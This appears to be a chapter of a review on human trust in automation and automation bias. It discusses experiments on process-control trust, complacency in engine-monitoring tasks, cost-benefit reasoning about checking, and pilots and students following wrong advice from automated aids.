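In the equation, trust returns to its old level if performance does, but *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by Lee and See, reports that trust in the plant experiment did not fully recover when the automation improved. Lee and See suggest this was because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automatic controller was working.

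### Trust compared with self-confidence

Whether someone uses an automatic controller depends on their confidence in their own manual control as well as their trust in the controller. Lee's second experiment also asked operators how confident they were in controlling the plant by hand. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's standing bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. A third experiment gave similar results with different faults. Operators tended to choose automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and to take over when their self-confidence was higher.

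Trust and self-confidence account for only part of these high percentages. Gao and Lee note that the model also used the operator's previous use of the controller, and people often carry on with what they were doing. The individual biases account for further differences between people. The experimenters controlled the faults but not the operators' attitudes, so the results show that the ratings and the choices moved together. They are weaker evidence that changing someone's trust would change what they do.

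Gao and Lee turned the comparison into a model of how operators choose between automatic and manual control. They define the preference for automation as trust minus self-confidence (*T* − *SC*). On every run, trust moves part of the way towards the operator's current belief about the automation, and self-confidence does the same with the belief about manual skill. The operator switches to manual control only when *T* − *SC* falls below −θ, and switches back only when it rises above θ. They needed this threshold because the 24 people whose data they used nearly always spent a whole four-minute run in one kind of control.

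With θ set at 0.27, and assuming trust and self-confidence both run from 0 to 1, an operator with a self-confidence of 0.9 will leave automatic control once trust falls below 0.63. For an operator with a self-confidence of 0.2, the threshold is −0.07, which is below the scale's minimum. Apart from random fluctuations, that operator stays with the automation however badly it performs.

The numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a user who finds manual control hard might accept a suggestion without much trust in it. Someone who struggles to steer a robot arm through four modes might do so because steering it manually looks worse. A researcher would learn little about that person's trust by watching them accept suggestions, and warning them that the aid makes mistakes might not change their behaviour much. Making manual control easier could change it more, since the alternative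 to accepting a suggestion would look better.

Low self-confidence can also sustain itself, because people can judge their manual skill only by using it. They didn't have to choose the automation to see how it performed, since every run in Gao and Lee's data began under automatic control. Starting the simulated operators with a poor opinion of the automation made little difference, because experience soon corrected it, but starting them with a poor opinion of their own skill had a large effect. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the four experimental conditions. This fit is less impressive than it sounds, because Gao and Lee chose some of the settings by searching for values that fitted these same data.

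Self-confidence can also be misplaced. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that copied their behaviour and performed equally well. They also cite a study of a car navigation aid, in which errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who could use their own knowledge of the streets, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

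### What trust rests on

In their review, Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting an aid into three kinds, which Lee and Moray had proposed in 1992. *Performance* is what the aid does, including how reliable it has been. *Process* is how it works, and whether its method suits the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether the user is using it for that purpose. People can infer one from another, for instance by guessing an aid's method from its results. Trust based on only one of these grounds tends to be fragile.

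The equation for the plant contains only performance, in the broad sense that includes faults, so it leaves out quite a lot. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant one, presumably because operators could learn to correct for a constant error. In a similar simulation published in 1996, Muir and Moray found that trust fell even when a fault had no effect on the plant's output. The equation allows for this, since *F* lowers trust separately from *P*.

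Lee and See describe trust as poorly calibrated when it exceeds the aid's capabilities (overtrust) or falls short of them (distrust). They also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, so it is poor if a large improvement in the aid barely changes a user's trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the aid or a particular moment. The *Royal Majesty* officers' trust in the GPS receiver had poor specificity in time because it stayed the same after the receiver lost the satellites.

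A fault in one controller did not reduce plant operators' trust in other controllers that worked independently. At the trade fair in Düsseldorf, by contrast, some wheelchair users who could not find the right suggestion came to distrust the arm's other suggestions as well. That may have been sensible, because a single program generated all the arm's suggestions, whereas the plant's pumps were separate devices. If the program had misjudged the user's goal, its other suggestions were probably wrong too.

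### Expectations before the first run

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2002 that people who had not yet used either kind of help expected an automated aid to do better than a human one in a visual detection task. According to Lee and See's discussion of the study, people were still more likely to disregard the automated aid, though they said they preferred it. An ordinary number of mistakes looks like a serious defect to someone who expects near-perfection, so high initial trust can lead to too little reliance once the mistakes become visible. Where mistakes are rare or hard to see, as with the 2023 robot arm, nothing corrects the expectation.

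In another pasteurisation experiment that Lee and See describe, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues let operators hand over control of a pump to either an automatic controller or what they believed was another person. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases, and trust dropped quickly when the controller's performance declined. Trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when operators thought the controller was automatic. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggested that operators feel fully responsible when they delegate to a machine because, unlike a human partner, it doesn't share the responsibility.

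It is less clear what people base their trust on at first. Muir and Moray's operators seemed to begin with faith in the automation and to judge its dependability and predictability later. They had read a description of its purpose before they saw how it performed. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust. The order in which people develop trust may depend on what they have been told beforehand, so it isn't safe to assume that every new user goes through the same stages.

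### Later measurements

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) pooled the research on what affects trust. Across 164 comparisons from 30 studies, the average difference between conditions was 0.48 standard deviations, a medium effect. Characteristics of the automation had an average effect of 0.53 and characteristics of the person 0.49. In the 16 studies that reported correlations, the gap was wider, with correlations of 0.41 for the automation and 0.16 for the person. This broadly supports Lee and Moray's emphasis on what the machine does, although in the comparisons the person's characteristics had nearly as large an effect. The meta-analysis had too few results on the environment, such as a person's other tasks, to calculate an effect.

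A pooled effect of this kind cannot show how trust develops. Yang and colleagues point out that most studies measured trust once, with a questionnaire at the end. Two people can give the same rating then even if one has been losing trust and the other gaining it.

Yang and colleagues also collected repeated trust ratings, but their experiment included far more failures than the simulated plant had produced. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures and were later shown 40 pairs, from which they had to pick the pictures they had seen. For each pair, they made a first choice, received a recommendation from an automated aid and then made a final choice. They then learned whether their final choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it would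 be wrong.

The results confirmed that trust rises after successes and falls after failures, and that a failure changes it more than a success does. The plant equation does not have separate rates for gaining and losing trust, and it restores most of the loss after one good run. A good run may have been stronger evidence in the plant, though, because it showed that a fault had gone away. When an aid makes scattered errors, one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. A later model by Yang and others replaces the weighted sum with a Beta distribution, a probability curve limited to values between 0 and 1, which avoids impossible values like the 11.4 above.

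In the experiment, equally wrong advice could also reduce trust by different amounts. Trust fell more when the person's final answer was wrong too, so people who ignored bad advice and got the answer right lost less trust in the aid. There was weaker evidence that trust also fell more after a failure when the person's first choice had been correct.

A correct recommendation raised trust more when the person had first chosen the wrong picture. If the same holds for controlling machines, people who find manual control hard will gain trust in an aid faster than others, because it more often succeeds where they would have failed. Their self-confidence is also already lower, so by Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence, both would make them more likely to use the aid. The picture task did not test this, because participants had nothing to steer and always made their own choice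 before seeing the recommendation. When a robot arm prompts its user before they choose, they lose the chance to find out that they would have chosen correctly.

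## Missed failures in engine-monitoring experiments

The ratings from the pasteurisation plant show how trust rose and fell, but not whether people who trust an aid watch it less. In the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues at the Catholic University of America planted failures in an aid and counted how many of them people caught. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the counts.

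### Two tasks by hand and one by computer

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a US Navy report (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes what is evidently the first experiment in more detail. Twenty-four adults worked on a simple flight simulation that showed three tasks side by side on one screen. The first task simulated steering, and they used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the middle of a window. In the second, they kept two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, and a pump occasionally cut out. The third task was to watch four gauges for engine temperature and pressure. A pointer normally wavered around the centre of its gauge, but in a malfunction it wavered around another point.

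A computer did most of the third task. When it detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the gauge within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the gauge went back to normal by itself.

Every ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. In each block, the computer caught 14 (87.5%) for a quarter of the participants and nine (56.25%) for another quarter. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. The researchers told all participants that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. They also told them to focus on steering and fuel, which matters when judging the misses.

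People whose computer had constant reliability caught 33% of its failures on average, while those whose computer varied in reliability caught 82%. The gap was not significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in each of the eleven blocks that followed. People who did all three tasks by hand caught more than 70% of the engine malfunctions, so the tasks were not simply too much for one person. In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and participants caught nearly all the failures whether reliability was constant or not. People missed most failures only when they had several tasks to do and a computer with constant reliability.

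Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the effect of constant reliability from the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a view of a device when they first use it and that the view hardens if the device behaves consistently. By this reasoning, people's view of an aid would not harden if its behavior kept changing. The level of reliability made no difference, which the researchers had not expected. Participants whose computer missed seven malfunctions in every block caught no larger a share of those misses than participants whose computer missed two.

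Automation could still help when users monitored it badly. If both constant groups caught a third of what the computer missed, the better computer and its user together dealt with about 92% of all malfunctions, well above what people managed by hand. The worse computer and its user dealt with about 71%, which was barely better than working without the aid. The varying computer and its user did best, at about 95%, even though that computer was on average worse than the better constant one.

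Parasuraman and colleagues switched off the computer's detection for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved but never reached the other group's level. They thought complacency could still limit performance after a total failure even if the aid had previously been right at least 99% of the time, but they did not test such a reliable aid. The group with the better constant computer had six people, each with two failures to catch per block, so each point on that group's curve is based on only 12 failures.

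### Rarer failures and more experienced people

No airline would install a monitor that missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, so Robert Molloy and Parasuraman ran a version, published in 1996, in which the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. About half of the participants detected the failure, and fewer did when it came late in the session than when it came early. This is close to what researchers call a first failure, the first time a user meets a fault in an aid that has so far worked. The 1996 experiment is a better model of the *Royal Majesty*'s loose cable than the 1993 one, although half an hour of reliable service is much shorter than the ship's three and a half years.

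Students who have just learned a simulation may also behave differently from professionals. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reports that complacency has been found in experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not remove it. Pilots missed failures in the flight simulation much as students did. Giving participants more practice at watching the gauges by hand before the computer took over did not help them much.

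In a study published in 2005, Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman tested air traffic controllers with and without an aid that pointed out pairs of aircraft on course to come too close. Controllers did better with the aid as long as it worked, but when it missed a conflict, they were less likely to notice that conflict than controllers who had no aid. Eye-movement recordings showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it.

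Putting the automated task where people were already looking did not prevent missed failures. In the standard layout of the flight simulation, the gauges sit to one side of the steering window. Moving them to the centre of the screen did not improve detection when the automation's reliability was constant. Researchers then laid the gauges over the steering task, so that participants could hardly steer without looking at them. Participants still missed failures because they looked at the right part of the screen without taking in what was there.

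Inexperience and an awkward screen do not fully explain the missed failures in these tests. Giving people the monitoring task back for a while helped.

### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people with several tasks miss failures because they move their attention from the automated task to the manual ones. Usually this means they look at the automated task less, but the overlaid gauges show that attention can also shift without any eye movement, because a person can look straight at a pointer while thinking about the steering. This explains why the effect disappears when monitoring is the only task, since no other task then competes for attention. In their review, they apply the same reasoning to automation bias, arguing that someone who accepts wrong advice often fails to attend to the information that contradicts it.

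The researchers in the original experiment did not measure eye movements. They only watched videos of the participants informally, and saw no clear difference between the groups. Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto repeated the experiment with an eye tracker and published the results in *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*, a volume edited by Vincenzi (2004). They again had 24 participants in four groups of six, and asked for trust ratings after every half-hour session.

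Much of the 1993 result held up. People with the better constant computer caught the smallest share of its failures. When Bagheri and Jamieson compared only the blocks where the computers were equally reliable, this group still did significantly worse than the varying groups, so the rarity of failures in a given block cannot be the whole explanation. But people with the worse constant computer did about as well as those with a varying one, whereas in 1993 that group had done about as badly as the group with the better constant computer. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that the procedures differed in some way the published description did not reveal. With six people in a group, chance could also produce such a difference.

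The eye tracker showed that people with the better constant computer left longer gaps between looks at the gauges, and across all participants, longer gaps went with more missed failures (a correlation of −0.57). The attention account predicts both findings, but the change in gaps over time fits it less well. That group's gaps grew over the first three blocks, as expected if people were becoming complacent, but from the fourth block on they shrank and approached those of the other groups. If the computer's steady performance was causing the complacency, the effect should have grown with exposure, or at least lasted.

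Bagheri and Jamieson suggest that the recovery may have occurred because these participants guessed they were missing failures and began to look more often. They encountered few failures and nobody told them when they had missed one, but they knew that the computer was imperfect. They also had the least confidence in their own ability to spot failures, though the difference fell just short of significance.

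A later and larger study found no sign that people paid more attention where failures were more common. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (2019), 96 people supervised three automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. They divided their looks about equally among the three and detected failures about equally well on each. They detected fewer failures when the workload was high, as we would expect from the attention account. They also overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, presumably because a false alarm draws the eye to something.

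According to the study, participants looked at the displays equally because people who watch several aids start with a single level of trust in the whole system. Lee and Moray found the opposite in the simulated plant, where a fault in one controller left trust in the others intact. The plant's faults were large and had visible results, which probably made it easier to tell a bad controller from a good one. In the 2019 task, people would have had to notice the misses before they could learn which display produced most of them.

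### How far trust explains the misses

Trust may explain why attention falls, if steady performance builds trust and people look less at an aid they trust. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested something like this in 1993, but they did not measure trust. When Bagheri and Jamieson did, the groups gave similar ratings, although one group missed far more failures than the rest. However, by their own estimate, their test had only about a 30% chance of finding a real difference between the groups.

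Across all participants, those who trusted the computer more tended to catch fewer failures (a correlation of −0.39) and leave longer gaps between looks (0.34). Squaring these correlations shows that trust shares 15% of its variation with detection and 12% with the gaps. The gaps share about a third of their variation with detection. These figures may overstate the relationship because they come from repeated measurements of the same 24 people, which are not independent of each other.

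Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that correlated people's trust in an aid with how much they depended on it. The average correlation across people was quite low, so more trusting people did not necessarily depend on the aid more. Failure to monitor is only one of the many kinds of dependence the review covers.

The most recent work supports the same conclusion. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US military aviators work on an updated version of the same flight simulation. The aviators could switch on automation for any of four tasks, and it was right either 70% or 90% of the time. How much they used it did not depend measurably on their general trust in technology or their stated trust in this automation. It depended more on the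 situation, as they more often handed over steering and fuel, the tasks that kept changing, and were more likely to accept a prompt to use the automation when their workload was high. Ranes and colleagues describe this as a gap between belief and behaviour. Seventeen people are too few to exclude a modest effect of trust, and the study measured how much the aviators used the automation, not how many of its failures they missed. On the whole, they were right to use it, since their scores rose by about one point for every 10% more automation.

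*The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025) presents an experiment that is closer to the engine-gauge task, because it separates acting when an alarm sounds from carrying on as usual when it is silent. The alarm was either always right or right 70% of the time, and its errors were mainly false alarms, mainly misses or a mixture. All three error patterns lowered trust by similar amounts, but false alarms mostly made people stop acting on the alarm, while misses mostly made them stop relying on its silence. The loss of trust could statistically explain some of the change in how people responded to the alarm, but not the change in how they responded to silence.

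Someone who misses an engine failure because the green light is still on has relied on the absence of an alarm. If Yamani's result holds up, the trust questionnaire is least informative about this kind of reliance, which led to the misses of 1993. However, Yamani calls error rates such as 30% unrealistically high for a real aid, and has turned to a monitoring task with highly reliable automation.

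The single-task experiment from 1993 had already suggested the same conclusion. Its participants caught nearly every failure, although they had no obvious reason to trust the computer less than the others did. They probably watched it because they had nothing else to do. The attention account's claim that people miss failures because their attention is elsewhere is therefore better supported than its claim that trust causes them to shift their attention.

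Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky proposed in 2000 that ordinary learning might be enough to explain why operators miss failures. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* simulates an operator as a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. The simulation reproduces both the poor monitoring of an aid with constant reliability and the improvement when reliability varies. A person who repeatedly sees a gauge go wrong and then correct itself gets practice at not responding. That habit could persist even in someone who would not rate the aid particularly highly.

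### When a check costs more than it saves

In 2000, Neville Moray, who had run the plant experiments with Lee, and Toshiyuki Inagaki challenged the assumption behind everything so far, that people who missed failures should have looked more often. Missing a failure does not prove complacency, because a person with several things to watch cannot watch them all at once, and even the best possible schedule of looks will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often a person ought to look and then show that they looked less often. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation safety consultancy, quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection that calling behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the design of the system.

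A participant could check the engine gauges on a reasonable schedule and still score poorly, because each failure lasted ten seconds at most. A participant who glanced at the gauges every 12 seconds and recognised every visible fault would catch 83% of the failures. With a glance every 30 seconds, the figure would be 33%. These rates happen to match the two averages from 1993 almost exactly. Catching every failure would require a glance every ten seconds, or 60 in a block. That is 30 glances for each failure caught with the better computer, and about nine with the worse one.

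Whether a check is worth making depends on what it costs and what it might save. Let *p* be the probability that the aid has failed at a given step, *L* the loss if the user misses the failure, and *c* the cost of a check. If a check always reveals a failure in time to prevent the loss, it pays when

*pL* > *c*.

Take a robot arm that may tip over a drink if it follows a wrong suggestion. Mopping up and starting again takes 200 seconds, and looking carefully at a suggestion takes one second. Checking then pays if the aid fails more often than once in 200 steps. The totals over 1,000 steps look like this:

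| | One failure in 100 steps | One failure in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 10 | 1 |
| Time lost without checks | 2,000 s | 200 s |
| Time spent checking every step | 1,000 s | 1,000 s |

Checking every step saves the user 1,000 seconds with the less reliable arm but wastes 800 seconds with the more reliable one. A user who never checks the more reliable arm will eventually spill a drink, and anyone who saw only the spill would probably conclude that the user had trusted the arm too much.

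By this reasoning, most participants in the 2023 robot-arm experiment were sensible to accept the prompts at once. They pressed the button about every 1.8 seconds, so checking each prompt for one second would have increased their time by more than half. A mistake with a virtual block lost them a few seconds at most, and the script rarely made one.

The rule needs accurate numbers, which people seldom have. The loss may be much larger than a wet table. If the drink is hot enough to scald, a user might be willing to spend an hour on checks to avoid one accident. *L* is then 3,600 seconds, and checking is worthwhile even at one failure in 1,000 steps. A check may also miss the fault, as with the overlaid gauges. If a careful look catches only half of the failures, it saves half as much time. With only a wet table at stake, checking an arm that fails once in 100 steps then saves no more time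 than it takes.

The failure rate is the hardest quantity to know. An arm with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 200 steps still has about a 5% chance of completing 600 steps without a failure, so a user needs to see a long run of good service to judge whether an arm is above or below that rate. Someone who has stopped checking may not even notice the failures that would correct a wrong estimate. They would notice a spilt drink, but the *Royal Majesty*'s officers saw nothing amiss until the ship ran aground. Their case also differs from the table because the fault lasted more than a day. One comparison with the Loran-C receiver at any time that afternoon would probably have exposed it. When faults persist, an occasional check can be well worth making even if checking every step is not.

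Gemma Innes-Jones, whom Aerossurance also quotes, proposed in 2012 that investigators drop the word complacency and ask whether a person who took a risk failed to see it or saw it and accepted it. In terms of the rule, the first person has underestimated *p* or *L*, while the second has done the calculation and accepts the result. Information about the aid's failures may help the first person, but it will not change the second person's behaviour unless checking takes less time or effort or failure has worse consequences.

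It is harder to say whether Moray and Inagaki's objection invalidates the 1993 result. The set-up favoured the objection, since participants were told to focus on steering and fuel, and a missed engine failure had no consequences in the simulation. But the participants who caught 82% of the failures steered and managed the fuel as well as those who caught 33%, and Bagheri and Jamieson also found no such difference between their groups. If checking the engines more often did not measurably worsen performance on the other tasks in either study, it is difficult to argue that the participants who checked less were saving their attention for something better. With so few participants, though, a small decline in performance could have gone unnoticed.

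A rational monitor should also look more often at a worse aid, because each look is more likely to find a failure. People with the worse constant-reliability computer did not catch a larger share of its failures in the 1993 experiment, which counts against the objection, but they did in the 2004 replication, which supports it. This was the only result on which the two experiments clearly disagreed, so neither finding is strong evidence. In the 2019 study, people looked equally often at displays that were right 70% and 95% of the time, which is further evidence that people do not finely adjust how often they look, at least when nobody tells them which aid is worse.

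Bagheri and Jamieson later tried to supply the standard that Moray and Inagaki had asked for. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns penalties to different ways of dividing attention in the flight simulation and calculates which is lowest. In this model the best monitoring schedule was the same however reliable the computer was, whereas under the simple rule above a more reliable aid deserves fewer checks. When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to the earlier data, they found that people with the steady, highly reliable computer had monitored less efficiently than the others. But these people became more efficient over time, so Bagheri and Jamieson rejected complacency as the explanation.

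Their conclusion goes a little further than the result. If complacency means monitoring less than is warranted, the longer gaps and higher costs suggest that these participants were complacent at first. The result does contradict the common view that a reliable machine gradually makes its operator less vigilant. But the result also depends on the costs that the model's builders chose, since the simulation itself assigned no cost to a missed failure. Later experimenters avoided this problem by using tasks in which they could specify exactly which checks were necessary, then counting how many of those checks people made.

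## Wrong advice in cockpit and life-support simulators

In the engine-monitoring experiments, people made errors when the aid was silent. An aid that recommends actions can also recommend the wrong one, and the user then has to notice the mistake and find a better one. Airline pilots face this problem when a computer helps them replan a flight around a storm. In an experiment published in 1994, researchers recorded how many routes pilots considered with and without the computer's suggestions.

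### Routes that pilots did not explore

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a program that displayed weather and possible routes on a map of the United States. Ten pilots used each of its three versions. With the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. The search version could also find the shortest route within limits that the pilot set for turbulence and rain. The automatic version ran this search before the pilot had done anything, with the limits set to no turbulence and no rain, and showed the result. Its users could still search and sketch for themselves.

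Every pilot worked through the same four cases. In the first, a line of thunderstorms lay across the route from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went north of it, but they differed in which routes they considered beforehand. Four of the ten sketchers worked out routes on both sides of the storm, and none of the other 20 pilots did. Six sketchers worked out more than one specific route, compared with one pilot in each of the other groups. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with suggestions took the computer's route. Only two sketchers chose that route, while six stayed farther from the storm.

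This is the most direct evidence that suggestions narrow the alternatives people consider, because the researchers recorded the routes instead of asking about them later. But they recorded only the routes that pilots worked out on the screen. One pilot with the automatic version talked about the tailwinds to the south without drawing a southern route, so he had at least thought of one.

Layton and colleagues traced the difference to a single decision. Sketchers built their routes one leg at a time, so partway along they had to choose between turning towards the destination and continuing north of the storm. When they zoomed in to decide, they saw that the turn passed close to the forecast storm, and many wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. The 20 pilots with suggestions did not have to look closely at that turn, and 18 of them looked at the finished route on the national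 map and thought it was fine.

The computer's route was acceptable in the first case, and its suggestions helped in the second. Four sketchers, who planned without suggestions, went south of the storm into headwinds, so they used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had not looked at the wind display. Of the 20 pilots with suggestions, 19 took the better northern route.

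For the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers chose weather that would lead the program to make a poor suggestion. The program treated forecasts as certain and proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. The researchers expected some pilots with the automatic version to accept this route, and four of the ten did, compared with three pilots with the search version and one sketcher. But nine of the pilots with the automatic version had explored routes in more than one direction, compared with five sketchers and three pilots with the search version.

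Several of the pilots who accepted the computer's poor route had already worked out a better, western route on the screen. They rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence in its last third. They then went back to the computer's route because they saw no other plausible choice, and they do not seem to have asked what would happen if the storms on either side of it moved or grew. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" too shallow a label for this, since the pilots had looked for alternatives and evaluated them.

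The four-to-one split is weak evidence that the automatic suggestion caused the poor choices. If five poor choices fell at random among the 20 pilots in those two groups, the split would be at least this uneven about 30% of the time. The sketcher who chose the eastern route reached it without any suggestion, by deciding on each leg separately and never comparing east with west. Another sketcher went so far east that he used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

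The first and third cases suggest different remedies. A user who has not thought of the alternatives needs to see them, but the pilots in the third case had seen one and still needed a fair comparison. Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer could show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They did not test this, and they warned that people might focus on the displayed routes and miss a better one. The robot arm in the 2023 experiment also offered several suggestions, but it ranked them, which gave users a default much like the pilots' eastern route.

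### Engine failures and ice

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) compared crews using electronic and paper checklists in a simulated engine shutdown. The signs were ambiguous, and the checklist pointed to the engine that was in better condition. 75% of the crews with the electronic checklist shut that engine down, compared with 25% of those with the paper one. Since some crews made the mistake even with paper, the automation cannot have caused all of the wrong shutdowns.

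Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues reported a more extreme result in 1998. They had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator in which an automated message falsely warned of an engine fire, while the other instruments showed no sign of one. Every pilot shut the engine down. The pilots had said in a questionnaire that such a message would not by itself justify a shutdown.

An airliner can fly with one engine off, and an engine fire can destroy it, so a pilot weighing whether a check is worth the time might sensibly act on a warning that is probably false. But many of the pilots later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. A pilot who shut down the engine only as a precaution would not have needed those signs, so the false memories suggest that at least some of the pilots believed the fire was real.

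Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) tested how 27 pilots responded to ice on an aircraft's wings or tail. Both can lead to a loss of control, but they require nearly opposite responses, so mistaking one for the other is dangerous. One aid told the pilots where the ice was, and another also told them what to do about it. According to the summary in Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), pilots responded correctly more often with either aid than with none when the aid was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than without an aid, especially with the one that recommended an action. They followed the wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

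The icing experiment is the most relevant of these cockpit studies to mode suggestions, because the pilots had little time and had to choose between actions. It suggests that a robot arm that displayed its estimate of the user's goal would do less harm when wrong than one that proposed the next movement. Ericka Rovira and colleagues (2007) found the same pattern in military command decisions, where accuracy fell most when an aid recommended a single best decision and was wrong.

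### Following an aid that people thought was worse than it was

Pilots have years of experience with dependable equipment, so perhaps they follow wrong advice out of habit. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment on 80 students who had no such experience. She published the experiment with Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge entered a red zone. Half had an aid that told them which button to press and when. These students were told that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and the map were always right.

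The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

On average, the students guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating the aid does not explain why they followed it. Telling them its real error rate would presumably have made them trust it more. They had all the information they needed to reject the wrong instructions, but to use it they had to look at a gauge or the map while steering.

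Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. The aid helped enough with ordinary events to outweigh the errors it caused. However, this count treats every event as equally important, and in a cockpit a few wrong actions could matter more than many correct routine ones. The students also had nothing to lose by making a mistake.

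### Which data people checked

None of these studies shows whether people who followed wrong advice had looked at the evidence against it. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin used a simulation that recorded this. Participants supervised a spacecraft's life-support system, which automatically controlled oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Occasionally a valve leaked or jammed, or a sensor failed. An automated aid then sounded an alarm and displayed a diagnosis. Participants had to send the right repair order while logging the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon whenever it appeared.

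The readings needed to check a diagnosis were hidden until the participant clicked on them. Each click showed the level in a tank, the flow through a valve or a graph of recent values for ten seconds, and the computer logged it. The researchers had worked out in advance which checks would fully verify each diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings and others three or four. The most complex required two readings and two adjustments to the system, because two faults looked alike until the participant intervened. The verification score was the proportion of the required checks that a participant made before sending the repair order.

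The score defines what counts as a complete check, but it does not show that a complete check is always worth the effort. However, the researchers had told participants to check the diagnoses, so an incomplete check at least fell short of the instructions.

In the first of two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 56 engineering students worked in four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The aid gave the second group only a diagnosis, gave the third a diagnosis and a list of actions, and carried out the actions for the fourth once the participant confirmed them. It gave 18 correct diagnoses over three 40-minute blocks and then a wrong one.

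While the aid was right, participants who had one made about 93.5% of the necessary checks. Over time they stopped opening readings that were merely useful but kept opening the essential ones, which seems a sensible way to save effort. On the most complex faults, those with the most automated aid skipped steps, usually the adjustments. Despite the earlier rate of checking, 18 of the 42 participants with an aid accepted its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without one identified the same fault correctly.

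The three aids led to similar numbers of errors, with six, seven and five participants accepting the wrong diagnosis. In the icing study, by contrast, a recommended action did more harm than a diagnosis alone. The results may differ because all three groups in Berlin saw the same wrong diagnosis, and anyone who believed it would choose the wrong repair whether or not the aid listed the steps. Groups of 14 are also too small to reveal a moderate difference between the aids.

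### Opening the right data and still missing the error

The logs show that some of the people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had skipped some of the checks, while the rest had opened all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey), also in the table, reports a related experiment that used the same kind of simulation.

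| | People given a wrong diagnosis | Accepted it | Had left out checks | Had made all the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 17 | about 14 | about 3 |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the people who left out checks fit the definition of complacency used so far, because they had already been careless while the aid was right. Participants who later accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened 49% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 89% among those who rejected it.

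It is harder to explain why some people made all the checks and still accepted the wrong advice. They might have noticed the contradiction and believed the aid anyway, or gone through the checks without taking in what they saw. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the diagnoses were correct. Those who accepted it spent no longer than usual. The researchers concluded that the second group had opened the data without paying attention to it. But the longer times could result from noticing the contradiction, and they do not show why some people noticed it and others did not.

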